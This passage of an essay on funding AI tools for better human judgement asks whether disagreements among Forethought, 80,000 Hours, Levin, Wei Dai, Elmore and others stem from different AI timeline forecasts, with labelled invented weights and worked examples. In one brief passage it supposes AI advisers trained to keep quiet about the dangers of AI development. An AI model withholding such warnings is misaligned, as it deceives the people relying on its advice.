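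If the computing power behind the largest training runs starts to grow markedly more slowly, a later arrival and a slower takeoff both become more likely, and the funder should move money towards benchmarks, data and claim-checking. Ord notes that companies drove much of the early growth by spending more and by redirecting existing chip capacity to AI, and neither can go on indefinitely. New factories take years to build. A moratorium would also buy time, but Ord accepts that developers might race as soon as it ended, so the funder should use that time to get the public system into use, not just to prepare its data.

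The case for the assistant rests on its score of 10 before 2029. A funder can test that score within a year by counting how many officials still consult the assistant each week and asking them to name a decision it changed. If most have stopped using it, the score is probably below 7, and the next grant should go to benchmarks, however soon AI arrives. If other departments have asked for their own copy, the next grant should pay for people to install it and train staff.

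## How far disagreements about priorities come from different forecasts

Two funders can agree on how many officials use an assistant and still want to spend the next grant on different tools. A common explanation is that one expects AI soon, or a fast takeoff, and wants tools for leaders, while the other expects a late arrival or a slow takeoff and wants public systems. If different forecasts explained most disputes among people who promote epistemic AI tools, they could stop arguing about tools and wait for better evidence on timing.

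Asking both sides to rank the tools under the same forecast of AI's arrival date and takeoff speed shows whether their disagreement comes from different forecasts. Suppose Anna would fund an assistant for ministers and Carlos would fund a public claim checker. Anna expects the main decisions before 2029, and Carlos expects them after 2036. If Anna would switch to the claim checker on Carlos's dates, the dates explain their dispute. If she would still choose the assistant because she doubts that voters would ever read a claim checker, they disagree about who would use the tool, and news about AI's progress won't settle their dispute. The test should include both an early and a late forecast, since two people may agree on what to build for 2028 but not for 2040.

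Most advocates of these tools have published their priorities without a forecast, so judging whether their disagreements come from different forecasts means looking at their stated reasons and whether those would still hold if AI arrived at a different date. Calling work urgent doesn't reveal a forecast, because a person might say it if they expect AI in 2028, or if they expect it in 2035 and think the tool needs eight years.

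### How many people should work on AI tools

In March 2025 Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, writing for Forethought, wanted around 30% of the people who work on threats to humanity's survival to focus on useful AI applications. They thought the share could easily pass half once those applications became important. 80,000 Hours later asked for a few hundred more people. The two figures are hard to compare because Forethought's depends on the size of the field. It would be 300 people in a field of 1,000, which is close to what 80,000 Hours asked for, but 1,500 in a field of 5,000. Forethought's share also covers tools that automate safety research or screen for dangerous pathogens, while 80,000 Hours counted only tools that help people judge what is true or cooperate.

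80,000 Hours and Forethought still differ. 80,000 Hours describes Forethought as more optimistic and says that its own view may underrate the field. Neither gives an arrival date. They share most of their premises, since 80,000 Hours drew extensively on Forethought's article and credits Vaintrob with helping on its guide.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the work will often do more good than direct technical research on safety, because it can steer much larger amounts of AI labour and few people have explored it. They also think more people can contribute to it than to politics, because builders can work in parallel instead of competing for a few positions of influence.

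80,000 Hours gives different kinds of reasons for caution: nobody yet knows which projects will be most useful, few jobs are advertised, companies may build the tools anyway, and some tools could help people do harm. It therefore recommends the work only to people who are good at handling ambiguity and choosing projects.

Suppose 80,000 Hours and Forethought both expect AI to automate AI research in 2028. 80,000 Hours hopes the first few hundred people could make it easier for more to follow, but there would be little time for a second wave. That is a reason to recruit more people at once, but an immature field might not be able to use them in time. If both expect 2040, starting small looks more sensible, and Forethought might accept slower growth. A shared forecast could therefore move their two numbers somewhat closer together, but it wouldn't remove the doubts about misuse or about whether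 companies will supply the tools.

A reader of Forethought's article put the right share closer to 5% and didn't mention dates either. The reader expected companies to build forecasting and negotiation tools because politicians and businesses would want them, and thought people worried about AI should concentrate on automating safety research. A co-author replied that the winner of the AI race would also have an obvious interest in safety research, so the market argument would count against concentrating on that too. The two also disagreed about which training data to collect and which work people worried about AI are best placed to do.

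### Lasting work or temporary gains

Finnveden prefers durable work, while Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept short-lived gains. Most of this disagreement would disappear if they shared a forecast.

Finnveden expects much of the work that improves tools in the short run to stop mattering after a couple of years. If both sides expected the main decisions in 2028, a tool finished in 2027 could still help, and his objection would be much weaker. If both expected them in 2034, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would have the same reason as Finnveden to look for lasting improvements, because they defend short-lived gains mainly for a critical period. They also allow for compounding benefits, such as data for later tools. Finnveden's Forethought essay similarly says that people who work on a temporary improvement may gain skills that help them improve later models faster.

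Both sides also want to help during the same period. Finnveden most wants good design for the systems that first greatly improve on unaided human judgement and are in use during the most dangerous period around the arrival of transformative AI.

It is less clear that the two sides had different forecasts. Finnveden's January 2024 project list, also for Forethought, was for worlds where transformative AI arrives in "the next 10 years or so". That describes the worlds he was planning for, not how likely he thought they were. His essay that August gives no date. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say that the best way to speed up a tool depends partly on the target timeline, but their main text doesn't name one. Different dates would explain the disagreement, but nobody has shown that they caused it.

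The speed of takeoff matters here too, because faster progress in general models shortens a tool's useful life.

### Planning for early or late dates

Levin's most direct disagreement with MacAskill and Taylor is about dates, but it doesn't depend on how likely each date is. MacAskill and Taylor deliberately leave those probabilities out of their Forethought note. Levin takes his from Greenblatt, whose split of decision importance he uses in his Multiplier post.

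If both sides accept Greenblatt's split, Levin still gives extra leverage to work aimed at early dates. MacAskill and Taylor recommend focusing on later dates for work that improves a future without an AI takeover, including work on better societal epistemics. They give no multipliers for that work, so the rising ones in the table are invented. The invented multipliers end at 1.3, which is about how much the chance of survival grew in the earlier example, where takeover risk fell from 30% to 10%.

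| Period | Decision importance (shared) | Levin's multiplier | Resulting weight | Rising multiplier | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 1 | 13% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 1.1 | 23% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 1.2 | 20% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 1.3 | 44% |

Even with the same forecast, switching from Levin's weights to the rising multipliers reverses the ranking of the earliest and latest periods. Using the invented scores from the previous section, the strategic assistant gets 5.5 and the public claim-checking system 4.2 under Levin's weights. Under the rising multipliers, the assistant gets 2.4 and the claim-checking system 7.1.

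The multipliers differ mainly because they suit different work. Levin favours early dates because few people are prepared and it is easier to see what needs doing. These reasons apply best to someone who can start now on preventing a takeover. For that person, MacAskill and Taylor also tend to favour early dates, though perhaps less strongly. To have three times as much leverage in 2027 as in 2035, an effort would have to cut takeover risk 3.9 times as much on Taylor's figures for the value of the future, or 4.6 times as much on MacAskill's.

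Levin also has different people in mind from MacAskill and Taylor. Levin's example is a person deciding whether to take a master's degree, while MacAskill and Taylor give separate advice to funders. A funder and a civil servant could hold all the same beliefs about AI and still be right to plan for different years.

Different forecasts of takeoff speed account for part of the disagreement. MacAskill and Taylor expect takeoff to be slower if AI arrives late, which would give institutions more warning. If both sides assumed a six-month takeoff regardless of when AI arrived, that argument for prioritizing late arrivals would disappear. Their other arguments, such as the extra years of research before AI arrives, would remain.

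### Forecasting or philosophical competence

Todd and Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, have both promoted AI systems that forecast and advise. Wei Dai worries more about whether AI will reason well on questions whose answers nobody can check. They weren't responding to one another, but someone with one grant might have to choose between their priorities.

Todd begins from the possibility that transformative AI will come soon, but his case doesn't rest on a date, because he says slightly better decisions would be worth a huge amount in almost any future. Gooen doesn't give a date. He expects AI to take over research and forecasting gradually, as self-driving cars have taken over driving, and prefers to ask what share of the work AI does. He is enthusiastic partly because language models are easier to study than people. Researchers can rerun a model on the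 same question, or change one part of a system and measure the effect.

Wei Dai raised a doubt in a comment on the LessWrong post *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion*. He wrote that today's AI needs far more data than a person does to learn something, and makes up for this by training on enormous amounts. This works for mathematics and coding, where data and feedback are plentiful, but not for philosophy or long-term strategy. If good judgement in those fields requires AI that learns as efficiently as people, developing such AI could make AI in general much more capable and bring the dangerous period forward. He asked how people working on good judgement could, in that case, avoid succeeding before work on alignment and other safety problems was ready.

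The post's author replied that progress might come from collecting examples of good reasoning on fuzzy questions, or from building elaborate systems around existing models. He had no ready examples of the first approach but thought a Future of Life Foundation competition might produce prototypes of the second.

Even if Todd, Gooen and Wei Dai agreed on when AI will arrive, whether in 2028 or 2040, Wei Dai's doubt about data would remain, because it concerns how anyone could train or check the system. A later date would allow more time to collect examples, but developers still wouldn't know which arguments to rate highly.

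Their dispute does involve a forecast, but it is about the order in which AI gains its abilities. *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, Forethought's interview with Wei Dai, discusses whether AI's wisdom must lag dangerously behind its skill at coding, maths and science. Forethought has also published the more hopeful view that philosophical competence may come by default as models improve. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who found Wei Dai's writings compelling, put the chance of that at 30 or 40% if developers succeed in making AI do what they intend, counting an AI as competent if it wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy. Two people could agree that superintelligence will arrive in 2032 after a two-year takeoff, but disagree about whether to fund moral-reasoning tools because one thinks competence by default is 30% likely and the other 90%.

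### Sorting the disputes

| Dispute | Would a shared forecast settle it? | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Around 30% of the field, or a few hundred people | Only a little | Immature field, market supply, misuse |
| Durable work or short-lived gains | Mostly, through the timeline and the speed of general progress | Little, beyond how much a temporary project teaches its builders |
| Plan for early dates or late ones | Not through the arrival date, but partly through takeoff | Which risk matters most, and whether the planner is a worker or a funder |
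| Forecasting tools or philosophical competence | No | Whether anyone can check quality, the order in which abilities arrive, and whether the work speeds up AI |

These four disputes can't show what share of all disagreements comes from forecasts, because they are few and involve people who read and comment on one another's work. A funder who ignores AI might well change priorities on hearing a credible forecast. Of the four disputes, different timelines account for one and contribute to others.

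An organisation that expects AI soon can still want public tools soon, alongside tools for leaders. Forethought proposes forecasting and scenario tools for governments and companies, but its December 2025 sketches for collective epistemics describe public tools that near-term AI could power. One of these, "community notes for everything", would add context to misleading material anywhere on the internet.

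*AI for epistemics*, another LessWrong post, gives a reason for urgency that doesn't depend on when AI arrives. It argues that feedback loops could make a society's judgement much better or much worse than in the past, which makes near-term work unusually important. The post also suggests that most of the task may be getting more people to try to understand things accurately more of the time. Someone who believes that will doubt a claim checker that people can ignore, whenever they expect AI to arrive.

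### Whether a good project should depend on a forecast

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks these arguments give timelines too much attention. Elmore (2025) argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most new forecasts don't matter to someone with a strong intervention, and that a project disrupted by every small revision to a forecast is probably too fragile to be worth doing. She proposes pausing the development of the most advanced AI until it is safe. She describes people who dropped projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spent months looking for faster ones, which were worse. She thinks they wrongly assumed that only work completed by their median date would count.

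Levin replied that some decisions do depend on when AI arrives. If the key choices will be made during the current American administration, campaigners need a different political strategy. Timing also affects whether today's safety research will apply to the models that matter, and when philanthropists should spend their money. Todd agreed with Elmore that nobody should change plans from month to month, but thought forecasts had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reassess their plans.

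David Manheim added that policies to deal with mass unemployment or a threat to humanity's survival would be the same whether AI was five years away or seven. That holds less well for tools, because each has its own lead time. Suppose an assistant takes one year to become useful and a public claim checker takes six. Moving the date of AI's arrival from five years away to seven hardly affects the choice to build the assistant, but it means the claim checker would be useful for a year instead of arriving too late. Moving the date from ten years to twelve affects neither choice much. Elmore is therefore right about most revisions, and a funder can find the exceptions by comparing each new forecast with the lead times of the tools it is considering.

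Some projects are also meant to change when advanced AI arrives. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* suggests that AI advisers with sound judgement might recognise uncontrolled AI self-improvement as dangerous and advise against it, so that people could coordinate on stopping it. The advisers would have to be powerful but not superhuman, and at least somewhat aligned. Their makers would also have to resist training them to keep quiet about the dangers of AI development.

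Giving both sides the same forecast is harder when one of the tools could change it. Suppose Anna's assistant helped persuade governments to delay automating AI research from 2028 to 2032. Carlos's claim checker would have four more years to gain readers, so he would have a reason to support the assistant even if he didn't share Anna's forecast. The two of them would miss this delay, the assistant's main benefit, if they argued only about which tool suited 2028.

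The same post describes how the plan could fail if groups trusted different advisers. Some would listen to cautious advisers while others raced ahead, which would give every group more reason to race. So the author's ranking depends on how many groups would use and trust the tool, as well as on when they could have it.

### What funders say

Funders have to rank real projects, so their reasons would be especially good evidence. Finnveden mentions in his Forethought essay that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid FutureSearch to develop tests of AI forecasting, but he doesn't give the funder's reasons or any forecast behind the grant. He worked for the funder as a research fellow, according to his Forethought profile, *Lukas Finnveden*, but he presents the essay as a personal view, so his own case for benchmarks can't stand in for the funder's reasons.

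The 2024 survey behind the multipliers in Levin's post suggests that people at Coefficient Giving saw more leverage in early arrival dates for AI, but that doesn't mean they thought those dates more likely. Levin also doesn't claim that Coefficient Giving uses his weights to choose grants.

In an April 2025 comment on Elmore's post, Gooen wrote that Open Philanthropy spent so much outside AI that, apart from a few employees, it didn't seem convinced of short timelines. This is weak evidence, since a funder may pay for farm animal welfare because it cares about animals, whatever it expects from AI.

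The Future of Life Foundation is even harder to classify by its timeline forecast. 80,000 Hours recommends the project examples that the foundation published for a fellowship, and *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* expresses hope that the foundation's competition will lead to better reasoning systems. Neither source gives the foundation's own reasons or a forecast. Its support for quick prototypes doesn't show that it expects short timelines, since a funder expecting long timelines could also start with prototypes.

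### Forecasts that suit the forecaster

People may also choose a forecast because it suits their project. Someone whose skills fit movement building has a good reason to plan for a late arrival, since that is when their work would be useful. They can plan for 2040 without believing that 2040 is likely, but after several years of explaining the plan to donors, they may start to say that AI will arrive then. An entrepreneur selling an urgent tool is tempted to forecast an early arrival.

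Elmore suspects that people are drawn to discussing timelines because it feels like a game with a right answer. Social influence may also affect people's forecasts. Levin says he basically defers to Greenblatt on when AI will reach each capability. Greenblatt usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to others, to avoid a cascade in which people copy one another's numbers. If several organisations adopt the same person's forecast, their agreement adds little evidence about AI, and their projects could share the same mistake.

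Levin argues that his weights count against a master's degree, and he mentions that he probably won't return to his own after a four-year leave. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the weights guided that choice or the choice made the weights more appealing. He took the main figures from other people, though, which left him less room to adjust them to suit his choice.

Claiming that a project works on any timeline can be just as convenient. A commenter on Elmore's post suspected that campaigning for a pause depended on timelines much more than she thought. The campaign's best strategy would depend, for example, on whether frightening incidents came early enough to change public opinion. Todd's claim that better decisions are valuable in almost any future is plausible, but it gives little help in choosing which tool to build first.

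Forecasts and priorities can also go together because both follow from another belief. Another commenter on the post argued that most timeline models depend on a few large assumptions, such as whether AI could improve its own software explosively. Someone who believes it could will tend to expect an early date and a fast takeoff, and may also think that a few people inside AI companies will make the decisions that matter. Changing only the date this person expects might not change which tool they prefer, but evidence that a shortage of chips would soon limit software improvement could change both.

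A funder can make these cases easier to tell apart by writing down, before the grant, what would change the decision. Anna might write in 2027 that she will move her money to the public claim checker if AI still can't lead most AI research by the end of 2029. If AI still can't do so by then and she moves the money, her forecast was guiding her choice, but if she finds a new reason to keep funding the assistant, it probably wasn't.
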